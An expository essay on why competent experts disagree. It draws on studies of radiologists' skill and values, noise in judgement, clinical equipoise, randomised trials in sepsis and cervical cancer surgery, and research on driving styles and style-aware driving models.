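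The obvious objection is that some radiologists may have had sicker patients. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* points out that this would raise both a radiologist's diagnoses and misses even if everyone were equally skilled. The researchers checked for this using 77 facts about each patient and X-ray order, such as age, temperature and earlier illnesses. Across all the hospitals, patients of radiologists who diagnosed more looked somewhat sicker, enough to predict about 10 additional misses per 100 diagnoses. The researchers then looked only at the 44 of 104 local hospital groups where patients' ages didn't differ significantly between radiologists. In those groups, the predicted number fell to about 2, but the actual number rose to 34. Patient differences not reflected in the 77 facts could still matter, but they would have to be large to reverse the result.

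So the radiologists differed in skill. To measure how much skill and values each contributed, Chan and colleagues needed a model with stronger assumptions, including that radiologists know how skilled they are and that their impressions of patients follow a bell curve. In this model, skill is the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition. It averages 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th.

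They then simulated what would happen if one source of variation disappeared:

| Change | Fall in variation of diagnosis rates | Fall in variation of miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has average skill | 39% | 78% |
| Everyone has average values | 29% | No significant change |

In this sense, skill explains 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. The percentages come from separate simulations, so they needn't add up to 100. Values and skill both affect how many patients a radiologist diagnoses, but differences between radiologists in the risk of a missed diagnosis come mainly from skill.

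### How sure should a doctor be before treating?

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, and let a miss be $\beta$ times as bad as a false alarm. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of $p\beta$, and treating has an expected cost of $1-p$. So the doctor should treat when

$$p\beta > 1-p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

Chan and colleagues estimate that $\beta$ is 6.71 for the average radiologist, who should therefore treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above $1/7.71$, or about 13%. This threshold is low because a course of unnecessary antibiotics is usually much less harmful than untreated pneumonia.

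$\beta$ is 5.60 at the 10th percentile, which gives a threshold of about 15%, and 7.91 at the 90th, which gives about 11%. Two equally skilled radiologists at these percentiles would disagree only about patients whose chance of pneumonia is between 11% and 15%. For the average radiologist, treating and not treating have about the same expected loss when that chance is almost exactly 13%.

The radiologists' values therefore seem fairly similar, but their average is less certain. Its standard error is 1.69, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.4 to 10, which corresponds to thresholds from 23% down to 9%. That interval is much wider than the estimated gap between individual radiologists.

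We should also be careful about calling $\beta$ a measure of values, because outside incentives and mistakes could affect it. A radiologist who overestimates their own skill may send too many people home, and their estimated $\beta$ would then imply that they care less about misses. The measure of skill has a similar problem. More skilled radiologists tended to spend longer on their reports, which suggests that skill is partly effort. If someone reads X-rays badly because they would rather finish early, their low measured skill reflects what they value.

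### Why a less skilled doctor may be right to diagnose more

Two radiologists with the same values should treat when the chance of pneumonia is above 13%. But they have to estimate that chance from an X-ray, and the same impression can indicate a different probability depending on which radiologist has it.

Suppose two radiologists have skills of 0.76 and 0.93, and an X-ray looks 1.2 standard deviations more suspicious than average to each of them. In the model, the chance of pneumonia is 13% given the less skilled radiologist's reading, but only 8% given the more skilled one's, because the more skilled radiologist can be fairly confident that a real case would have looked worse. The less skilled radiologist can't be that confident, and so should diagnose the patient.

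We can work out the consequences from the model's formulas, using its estimates of how common pneumonia is and how bad a miss is. The table gives approximate results per 1,000 patients, with the total cost measured in false alarms and calculated before rounding:

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled, own best cut-off | 95 | 49 | 5 | 85 |
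| Less skilled, own best cut-off | 118 | 82 | 15 | 185 |
| Less skilled, made to diagnose as many as the more skilled | 95 | 62 | 19 | 188 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients and misses more cases, as in the veterans' hospitals, even though both radiologists have the same values. If a guideline made them diagnose the same number of patients, the less skilled one would raise about 20 fewer false alarms but miss about 3 more cases. Since each miss is as bad as 6.71 false alarms, the guideline would make things slightly worse.

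The harm is tiny both in this example and in the researchers' simulation, which measured welfare on a scale where 0 is the present situation and 1 is a world without errors. Imposing the best single cut-off on everyone changed welfare by −0.002, with a standard error of 0.015, so the effect could easily be zero or slightly positive. Giving each radiologist the right cut-off for their skill raised welfare by only 0.004. Training everyone below the 25th percentile of skill up to that level raised it by 0.059, and combining the readings of two radiologists raised it by 0.348, though this last figure is probably too high because it assumes that colleagues make independent mistakes. The study shows that uniform guidelines *can* do harm, but for pneumonia the better reason to avoid them is that they would achieve very little.

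This conclusion depends on the radiologists having roughly the right values. If society thought a miss was much less serious than they do, a common cut-off could help a lot.

Lower skill also doesn't always justify diagnosing more patients. Someone who couldn't read X-rays at all would have to give every patient the same 5.1% chance of pneumonia. This is below the 13% threshold for diagnosis, so the best policy would be to diagnose nobody.

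### What happens when researchers assume equal skill or equal values

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery usually caused by a blood clot. In records of 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, doctors who ordered more scans found an embolism in a smaller share of them. Abaluck and colleagues assume that doctors are equally good at judging risk, and that each orders a scan when the patient's risk exceeds the doctor's personal threshold. A doctor who scans more of the same kinds of patients must then have a lower threshold. Abaluck and colleagues compare these thresholds with their own estimate of the best one and conclude that 84% of doctors scanned too many people.

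Doctors can be equally skilled without being highly skilled. These doctors gave too little weight to known risk factors in patients' medical histories, and sometimes too much weight to symptoms. In the researchers' simulations, stopping all excessive scanning raised the net benefit of the scans by 60%, while weighting the risk factors correctly raised it by more than 300%. By assumption, all the doctors shared the more harmful mistake, misweighting the risk factors, so a study of their disagreements alone would not have found it.

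Currie and MacLeod (2014), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, made the opposite assumption, that doctors have the same preferences but differ in skill. They used records of births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006 to estimate how suitable each woman was for a caesarean section, and then measured how strongly each doctor's decisions depended on this. In a later review, Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, connect the method to the ROC curve. If $\rho$ is the probability that a woman needs a caesarean, then

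$$\Pr(\text{caesarean}) = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\rho + \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of women needing the operation who get it from this doctor, and FPR is the share of the others who get it.

Suppose one doctor performs caesareans on 90% of the women who need one and 10% of those who don't, while another performs them on 70% and 30%. If a woman has a 20% chance of needing a caesarean, the first doctor has a 26% chance of operating and the second 38%. If she has an 80% chance of needing one, the figures are 74% and 62%. The second doctor operates more often on women who probably don't need it and less often on women who probably do, so a greater preference for surgery alone can't explain the difference.

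Currie and MacLeod estimate that improving diagnostic skill by one standard deviation would reduce caesareans by 15.5% among the lower-risk half of women and increase them by 5.5% among the higher-risk half. Bad outcomes would fall by 15.3% in the lower-risk half and 9.1% in the higher-risk half. This finding is a stronger argument against uniform targets than the one about pneumonia. If a hospital tells every doctor to do fewer caesareans, the doctors who are good at diagnosis may have to refuse operations to women who need them.

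But the difference between TPR and FPR measures skill only if doctors have similar thresholds. For the radiologist in the first table of this section, the difference is 65 percentage points at the medium cut-off and 55 at the other two, even though the radiologist's skill is the same. So some of what Currie and MacLeod attribute to skill could be due to values, and some of what Abaluck and colleagues attribute to thresholds could be due to skill.

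Chan and colleagues could avoid both assumptions because they had nearly random assignment and could count misses. Neither of the other studies had random assignment. Counting misses would also have been hard for pulmonary embolism. Currie and colleagues note that many people with the condition die outside hospital and never appear in the claims data.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) popularised another way to break down disagreement. The book covers cases such as two judges in the same courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime. UChicago News describes a 1981 study in which 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and all agreed on a prison term in only three.

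*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, sets out the terms. *Level noise* is a consistent difference between judges, such as one being harsher overall. *Pattern noise* is the rest of the disagreement, which arises because judges respond differently to particular cases. Their squares add up to the square of the total, called system noise:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

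For example, suppose two judges each sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster:

| | Burglar | Fraudster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Judge 2 | 6 years | 12 years | 9 years |

The variance between the judges is 1 for the burglar and 9 for the fraudster, an average of 5. The judges' average sentences are 5 and 9 years, and the variance of these two averages, 4, is the squared level noise. The remaining 1 is the squared pattern noise, which arises because the second judge is 2 years harsher than the first on the burglar but 6 years harsher on the fraudster.

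*Occasion noise* is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences such as tiredness. To measure it, researchers have to give the same judge the same case again, as in the studies where doctors read the same scans twice.

Distinguishing level noise from pattern noise doesn't show whether experts differ in values or in skill. The less skilled radiologist who diagnosed 118 patients instead of 95 had the same values as the other one, but the difference between them would count as level noise. Values can also produce pattern noise, for instance if the second judge thinks fraud is an especially serious crime. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) gives a similar example from science, where experts who assess research may consistently differ in which qualities they value most.

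Occasion noise is the hardest kind of variation to defend as legitimate, because being tired is not a reason to give someone a longer sentence or a different diagnosis. At best it is harmless, when a doctor is choosing between equally good treatments.

Level noise is legitimate when it comes from doctors choosing the right cut-offs for their own skill, although patients would still be better off if the less skilled doctors improved. Level noise and stable pattern noise can also be legitimate when they come from values the expert is entitled to apply. For example, a research funder might deliberately appoint one assessor who cares most about originality and another who cares most about rigour. A surgeon has a weaker claim to apply personal values because the patient has to live with the result. A judge's claim is also weaker, since people who commit the same crime should get similar sentences.

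"Noise" means variation in judgements that ought to be identical. Calling a disagreement noise therefore assumes that the experts should have agreed, so it can't settle these questions.

### Where the method works

The method that Chan and colleagues used requires that cases reach experts more or less at random and that researchers can find out who was wrong after at least one of the two decisions. For instance, if judges release some defendants on bail and jail others, researchers can see which of the released defendants commit another crime. They can't see what the jailed defendants would have done, but they can often estimate it if courts assign defendants to judges at random.

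The third requirement is an agreed fact that the expert can be right or wrong about. Whether a patient has pneumonia, for example, doesn't depend on the radiologist's values. Many expert judgements have no such agreed fact. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of research on doctors' inconsistency, distinguishes predictive judgements, which aim at a true value, from evaluative judgements, for which no true value exists. It adds that many predictive judgements in medicine can't be verified. A doctor may predict that one treatment will work better than another, but each patient gets only one of them, so nobody sees what the other would have done.

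Iain Chalmers's ankle case would not meet this requirement. An X-ray can show whether the bone is broken, but whether plaster is the correct treatment also depends on how much he minds pain or muscle wasting. The method also assumes one correct decision for each condition, such as antibiotics for people with pneumonia and none for people without it. If a cast and a brace would have healed the ankle equally well, a researcher using this method would still have to count one of the two surgeons as wrong.

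## What happens when rival medical practices are compared by results?

Researchers can compare the two surgeons' treatments in large groups of similar patients, although nobody can find out how Chalmers's own ankle would have healed under the other treatment. If researchers assign the treatments at random, the groups should differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference in results is good evidence that one treatment is better. However, under a common standard in research ethics, a surgeon as certain as Chalmers's British one could not take part in such a trial.

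### Whose uncertainty counts?

A doctor who knows that one treatment is better should offer it, so the doctor may leave the choice to chance only when uncertain which is better. Ethicists call this standard *equipoise*. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that the usual understanding of equipoise made trials almost impossible, because it seemed to require the evidence for the two treatments to be exactly balanced in the investigator's mind. Freedman called this *theoretical equipoise*. A hunch or the first few patients' results could upset the balance.

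Freedman instead proposed *clinical equipoise*, which exists when there is "an honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about the preferred treatment. Investigators may strongly prefer one treatment, as long as they accept that colleagues they consider responsible and competent prefer the alternative. On this view, the British surgeon could have entered Chalmers in a trial without doubting his own judgment if he considered surgeons like the American one responsible and competent.

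Freedman added a second condition, that the trial must have a reasonable chance of settling the dispute. This makes sense only if experts disagree because the profession doesn't yet know the answer. If their disagreement already showed that the treatments were equally good, there would be nothing to settle. Freedman writes that "good medicine" is indifferent between the treatments in the meantime, but this is about which treatment a doctor may properly offer, and patients may still do much better on one of them.

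### A dispute that ended in a near-tie

Doctors have long disagreed about how to treat sepsis patients whose blood pressure stays low after a first infusion of fluid. Some give several more litres before starting vasopressors, while others start vasopressors early and give less fluid. Tang and colleagues' work on set-valued policies suggested that such choices are often nearly equivalent, but it relied only on past records.

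The CLOVERS trial tested the two approaches on 1,563 patients at 60 American centres. In *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023) report that the restrictive group received a median of 1.3 litres of fluid over the next 24 hours and the liberal group 3.4 litres. Vasopressors were given to 59% of the restrictive group and 37% of the liberal group. By day 90, 14.0% of the restrictive group and 14.9% of the liberal group had died before they could go home. The trial's safety board had stopped enrolment short of the planned 2,320 patients because it saw no sign of a difference between the groups.

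### A dispute that ended with one side wrong

Surgeons treat early cervical cancer by removing the womb and some surrounding tissue, either through a large cut in the abdomen or with keyhole surgery. *Protective operative techniques in radical hysterectomy in early cervical carcinoma* reports that earlier reviews had found that keyhole patients lost less blood, left hospital sooner and had similar cancer outcomes. These reviews relied mostly on old records. *Results of a German wide survey towards current surgical approach* describes keyhole surgery as the standard choice in Germany and the rest of Europe by 2018.

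In that year Ramirez and colleagues published the LACC trial, which randomly assigned 319 women to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery. *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* gives the results:

| | Keyhole | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Alive without cancer at 4.5 years | 86.0% | 96.5% |
| Alive at 3 years | 93.8% | 99.0% |

The difference at 4.5 years was 10.6 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 16.4. The death rate was about six times as high after keyhole surgery. That ratio is imprecise because few women died, but even the lower end of its confidence interval is 1.8. The researchers had planned to enrol 740 women but stopped early. Complications and quality of life did not differ significantly, so keyhole surgery had no obvious benefit to offset the extra deaths.

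Many competent surgeons missed this because no one could notice the extra deaths without a comparison group, whereas the shorter hospital stays were obvious within days. The three-year figures imply about 52 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. A surgeon who did 20 of these operations a year would therefore lose, on average, one more patient from each year's group within the following three years.

Before the trials, both disputes had competent doctors on each side and only weak evidence from past records. Nobody could have told from the disagreement that the choice mattered much more in one dispute than in the other. Following the majority would have been harmful for cervical cancer, since a machine trained on European surgeons' choices in 2017 would have learned to recommend the more dangerous operation.

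### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

In CLOVERS, the death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with less fluid, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The results are compatible with no difference, but also with less fluid leading to 44 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, or 26 more. Shapiro and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 4.5 points, so it could easily have missed a difference of 2 points, or 20 deaths per 1,000.

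To show that two treatments are about equally good, researchers first have to decide on an *equivalence margin* $\delta$, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They can then claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within it:

$$-\delta < \text{lower limit} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{upper limit} < \delta$$

CLOVERS would just pass with a margin of 4.5 points and fail with a margin of 4. But the researchers hoped to find a benefit of 4.5 points, so a difference of that size can hardly be too small to matter. A margin chosen after seeing the results also proves little. The interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, and its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so narrowing it to 1 point either side would take about 19,000 patients. Even a trial that large would not prove that the results are exactly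 equal. The margin plays the same role as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the definition of a nearly optimal policy.

Sometimes researchers only want to show that a treatment isn't much worse than its rival, perhaps because it is cheaper or gentler. They can test this with a *non-inferiority* trial, where the result depends only on the end of the interval that shows how much worse the treatment could be. LACC was one such trial, and a more recent one compared two kinds of dialysis for critically ill patients. According to HealthDay's *Intermittent Hemodialysis Not Noninferior to Continuous Renal-Replacement Therapy* (2026), serious kidney-related events were 6.28 points more common with intermittent than with continuous treatment, with an interval from −1.22 to 13.79. The interval includes zero, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the trial did not establish non-inferiority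 because intermittent dialysis could be almost 14 points worse.

The choice of outcome can also make a result look more like a tie than it is. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) tested fluids against early vasopressors again in ARISE FLUIDS, a trial with 963 patients in its main analysis. They counted how many of the first 90 days each patient spent alive and out of hospital. The median was 76 days in both groups, with an interval of 2.7 days either way. But a median barely changes if a few more of the sickest patients die, because it describes the patient in the middle. By day 90, 16.4% of the early-vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died. The interval for the relative risk runs from 0.85 to 1.54. Applied to the fluids group's 14.4%, that range means early vasopressors could lower the death rate by about 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 8.

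Doctors then disagreed about whether the trial had found a tie. In MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, one of the investigators said that clinicians can safely use either strategy. A specialist whose comment appeared on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal was not sure that the strategies were equivalent, because the main outcome hid the higher death rate. Other outcomes didn't clearly favour either strategy. Doctors reported fluid on the lungs in 5.0% of the fluids group and 0.6% of the vasopressor group, though they knew which treatment each patient had received and may have looked harder for it in the fluids group. However, the vasopressor group needed more intensive care beds.

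### A tie on average

Imagine that half of all patients have a 90% chance of survival with treatment A and an 80% chance with B, and that for the other half the chances are reversed. A trial would show 85% survival with either treatment. A doctor who gave everyone A and a doctor who gave everyone B would do equally well, but one who could tell which patients needed which treatment would achieve 90%. Each patient in this example has a single best treatment, and neither of the first two doctors' policies is optimal.

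Something like this may have happened in CLOVERS. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* looks at 196 of its patients, whose kidneys may cope badly with extra fluid. Subtracting them from the trial's totals gives the figures for everyone else:

| Deaths before going home | Restrictive | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 109 of 782 (14.0%) | 116 of 781 (14.9%) |
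| Advanced kidney disease | 20 of 92 (21.7%) | 41 of 104 (39.4%) |
| Everyone else | 89 of 690 (12.9%) | 75 of 677 (11.1%) |

In the table, patients with advanced kidney disease did much better with less fluid, and other patients did slightly worse. The difference in the last row is well within what chance could produce. The kidney result is stronger, with the death rate roughly halved and an interval from 0.29 to 0.85, but researchers analysed this group after the trial was over. Anyone who examines enough groups will find one with a striking difference. A new trial in patients with kidney disease could check the result.

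A trial also provides no evidence about the patients it leaves out. In CLOVERS, doctors had to approve each patient's participation, so patients they thought needed one particular treatment did not take part. Doctors who disagree about those patients can't cite the trial as evidence that either choice is fine.

### Surgeons are better at the operation they practise

The results of an operation can depend on who performs it, whereas drug trials can usually assume that a pill works equally well whoever prescribes it. Cook, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Surgeons' and methodologists' perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design*, note that surgeons who can perform both operations in a trial often prefer one or have more expertise in it.

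Suppose that two operations are equally good in practised hands, with these invented success rates:

| | Operation A | Operation B |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons who mostly perform A | 90% | 80% |
| Surgeons who mostly perform B | 80% | 90% |

In an ordinary trial, each surgeon performs both operations. Suppose surgeons succeed in 90% of cases with the operation they usually perform and 80% with the other. If surgeons who mostly perform A treat 80% of the patients, A will succeed in $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 80 = 88\%$ of cases and B in 82%. The 6-point difference would come entirely from who was operating.

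Researchers can avoid this by assigning each patient at random to a surgeon who specialises in A or one who specialises in B. In this example, both operations would then succeed 90% of the time. Van der Linden suggested the idea in 1980, according to *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears*, but researchers rarely used it. Devereaux and colleagues revived it in 2005 under the name *expertise-based* trials.

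An expertise-based trial compares two operations together with the surgeons who perform them. If more talented surgeons tend to specialise in one operation, it will look better than it is. Recruiting patients can also be difficult. *Recruitment challenges in surgical trials* (Pike, Angelini and colleagues, 2013) describes an expertise-based trial of two kinds of heart bypass that struggled to recruit, partly because patients didn't want to be randomly assigned to an unfamiliar surgeon.

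Differences in how much practice surgeons had could in principle have contributed to the LACC result, and *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* notes that experts still dispute whether keyhole surgery is worse in every case. But patients have to choose among surgeons with the skills they currently have, so a trial of such surgeons is useful to them.

### Using disagreement as data

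If every doctor treated a condition the same way, medical records could not show whether another way was better. When doctors differ, similar patients get different treatments, and researchers can compare what happens to them.

The OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used this approach. Doctors treating septic shock usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, but they disagree about when to add it. In records from one Boston hospital, doctors gave vasopressin to nearly half of the patients, typically once the norepinephrine dose had reached 0.28 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In records from 18 Pennsylvania hospitals, doctors gave it to about a quarter, typically once the norepinephrine dose had reached 0.60.

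The researchers trained a reinforcement learning program, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, on 3,608 patients from California. Each hour, the program could start vasopressin or wait. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose. The researchers applied the learned rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas the doctors gave it to 31%, and it would usually have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose than the doctors did. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

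The main problem is that something else may influence both the treatment and the outcome, which is called *confounding*. The radiologists got their patients almost at random, but doctors choose which patients get vasopressin. Suppose that the drug has no effect on survival. At an attentive hospital, 30% of patients die and 80% get the drug early. At a less attentive one, 40% die and 20% get it early. If each hospital treats 1,000 patients, 32% of those who get the drug early will die, compared with 38% of the others. The drug would appear to save six lives per 100 patients. Confounding can also make a treatment look harmful, as it may have done for the highest doses in the sepsis study by Tang and colleagues.

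Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain their result, an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both following the rule and survival by a factor of about 1.46, which is not a very strong link. The records didn't include, for example, the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it. The association was also no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward the same weight. So the apparent advantage depended partly on how the researchers had defined success. *ABC'S of AI* adds that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs together gave a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so the benefit in OVISS was larger than one would expect.

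### Testing early vasopressin in 2026

A randomised trial called VASSPR has since tested whether doctors should start vasopressin earlier. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and at 0.4, in a randomised starting order. The recommendation therefore depended on the hospital and month in which a patient was treated. Both thresholds were within normal practice, and doctors could depart from them.

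According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), 31.8% of patients died within 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0% under the later one. If we treat the 3,959 patients as two equal groups and ignore clustering by hospital, the 95% interval runs from about 4 percentage points fewer deaths with the early strategy to about 2 points more.

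The death rate fell by 1.2 points, whereas an odds ratio of 0.81 would have cut it from 33% to about 28.5%, so the result looks disappointing for OVISS. But the trial didn't test the program's rule, which also took account of organ failure, lactate and the time since shock began. Treatment under the two strategies also overlapped. Among the patients they were most likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the later one, so a real benefit for those whose treatment changed could be hard to see in the average.

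Peltan concluded that hospitals can take the more conservative approach and use their resources wisely. If survival is the same with both strategies, waiting is better because it costs less. But if the 1.2-percentage-point difference is real, starting early would save 12 lives for every 1,000 patients, which would probably be worth the price of the drug.

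## Why do competent drivers drive differently?

Researchers study why drivers differ mostly by using questionnaires and recordings of how people drive. Recordings show speed, acceleration, lane changes and the gap to the car in front. Researchers often divide this gap by the driver's speed to get the *time headway*. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), a gap of 40 metres is a headway of two seconds. Another common measure is *gap acceptance*, the smallest gap in traffic that a driver will turn or merge into.

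Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015), in *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, define a driving style as a habitual way of driving that is characteristic of a driver or a group of drivers. This excludes differences that come entirely from the road or traffic, so braking for a red light doesn't count as a style unless the driver habitually does it in a particular way, such as late. One person can have several styles, for example one for the city and another for the motorway. Some researchers treat style and skill as independent, but Sagberg and colleagues think that style partly depends on skill.

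### Asking drivers and recording them

The best-known questionnaire comes from *The multidimensional driving style inventory* (Taubman-Ben-Ari, Mikulincer and Gillath, 2004). Drivers rate themselves on 44 items. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, and found eight styles: dissociative (easily distracted), anxious, risky, angry, high-velocity, distress reduction (relaxing at the wheel), patient and careful. The number of styles is not firmly established. *Measuring driving styles*, a study of 364 people in the Netherlands and Belgium, found only five of the eight.

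*The multidimensional driving style inventory a decade later* (Taubman-Ben-Ari and Skvirsky, 2016) studied 1,436 young drivers and 3,409 older ones and concluded that driving style is a "relatively stable" trait. It found that style had little to do with people's backgrounds, apart from gender and ethnicity. A study that followed the same people for years would provide stronger evidence of stability.

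Recordings give more direct evidence. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Person2Drive, a dataset of 50 people driving the same four one-kilometre routes in a simulator. Each person drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 55 hours of driving across all participants. The dataset labels each drive by driver rather than by a style such as "aggressive". Similarity between drives, calculated from ten measurements on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.941 for the same person and 0.681 for different people.

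So these drivers had recognisable habits. But the researchers chose the ten measurements that varied most between drivers, which makes people look more distinct than a random set would. Most of each person's drives also repeated the same two routes. Someone who takes a roundabout the same way eight times may still drive differently on a motorway, or when late for work.

People can also change their style on request. In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) had 15 people drive simulated routes three times each, under different instructions, and recorded about two hours of driving on 55 routes. The conservative instruction was to drive slowly and yield whenever possible, and the neutral one was to follow the law at a reasonable speed. The aggressive one was to tailgate, cut off merging cars, and drive as fast as possible without crashing. Mean speeds were 9.8, 13.2 and 17.5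 mph, respectively. Part of this difference was inevitable, because the conservative instruction included a target speed. Still, a single recording may show what a driver was trying to do that day but little about their skill or habits.

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the three recent datasets, can't separate habits from passing circumstances because it labels clips rather than drivers. An aggressive clip could show a habitually aggressive person or a careful one in a hurry. The dataset contains nearly 30,000 clips of real driving from the United States and Singapore. A set of rules classified each clip by features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other cars, and an AI model classified it from the video. A clip was labelled aggressive if either method classified it that way, conservative only if both agreed, and normal otherwise, so "aggressive" was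 an easier label to get than "conservative". Among clips of lane changes, 32.4% were labelled aggressive and 12.7% conservative, compared with 10.8% and 4.1% for clips of cars following a lane.

### Scoring safety and style together

Hao and colleagues also used their clips to test whether driving models do better when they know which style to drive in. Their score keeps the structure of an earlier one from the NavSim simulator:

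$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids causing collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable part of the road. Both requirements are the same for every style. The rest of the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, so a car that hits another vehicle scores zero however well it matches the style.

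The fraction contains the parts that depend on style. TTC is about time to collision, and the car passes if any predicted collision is at least 0.8 seconds away for the aggressive style, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. C is comfort, where the limits on acceleration and jerk are 20% looser for aggressive driving and 20% tighter for conservative driving. EP is progress, which compares the distance $d$ that the car covers in four seconds with the distance the recorded driver covered:

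$$\text{EP} = \max\left(1 - 1.2\left(\frac{d-d_{\text{human}}}{R}\right)^2,\; 0\right)$$

The tolerance $R$ increases with the driver's distance. If the driver covered 20 metres, $R$ is 5, so a car that covers 23 metres scores 0.57. Driving too far lowers the score as much as falling short by the same distance.

The researchers tested four models with and without a style label as an extra input:

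| Model | Score without label | Score with label |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 63.7 | 60.0 |
| TransFuser | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| WoTE | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 79.3 | 84.1 |

Three models improved on both safety requirements and matched the recorded driver's progress more closely. AD-MLP, which receives no sensor data about the road, became less safe.

Knowing the right style for each clip accounts for little of the improved DiffusionDrive's 4.8-point gain. When the researchers gave the model the same label for every clip, it scored 83.9 with "conservative" and 83.0 with "aggressive". The correct labels added only 0.2 points over calling everything conservative. The labels may have helped during training by keeping incompatible ways of driving apart, or the extra layers that process the label may have made the model better.

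The labels also reveal part of the answer, because they depend on how fast the recorded driver went and the progress score rewards the model for covering the same distance as that driver. A higher score shows a closer match to the recording, which may or may not be what a passenger would want.

### Four reasons to drive faster

Styles can be nearly tied on one measure and still differ on others. Srewa and colleagues trained a driving agent on their recordings and tested it on 220 simulated routes:

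| Style | Driving score | Speed (m/s) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 89.6 | 5.05 | 33.1 |
| Neutral | 87.6 | 5.52 | 31.2 |
| Aggressive | 88.7 | 6.05 | 27.9 |

The driving score combines how much of each route the agent completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. By this measure alone, the three policies are about equally good, but someone who also cares about time or comfort would prefer one of them. Human drivers may not be so evenly matched, because the agent's aggressive style was only 20% faster than its conservative one, compared with a 79% difference among the people it learned from.

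A simple model can show how drivers' values might affect their speed. Suppose that driving one kilometre at speed $v$ has a cost $a/v$ for the time it takes and a cost $bv^2$ for the expected harm from crashes. The total is lowest at

$$v^* = \left(\frac{a}{2b}\right)^{1/3}$$

If one driver values time twice as much as another, $a$ doubles and the best speed rises by 26%. Each driver has exactly one best speed, but driving 10% faster or slower than that raises the total cost by only about 1%. Even if the two drivers swapped speeds, each one's cost would rise by only 5 or 6%. So some of the variation between drivers could arise because many speeds are almost as good as the best one, even if the drivers' values also differ.

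But someone could drive 26% faster for other reasons:

| Reason | Change in expected harm per kilometre |
|---|---|
| Values time twice as much | +59% |
| Ignores the half of the harm that falls on other people | +59% |
| Underestimates the harm by half | +59% |
| Is skilled enough to halve the harm at any given speed | −21% |

The first three drivers go equally fast and cause equal harm, so we can't tell them apart by their speeds or crash records. The driver who ignores harm to others may be driving optimally by their own standards, but the pedestrians who bear the risk never agreed to those standards. The driver who underestimates the harm is making a mistake and would want to slow down after learning how large it is. Only the most skilled driver is both faster and safer.

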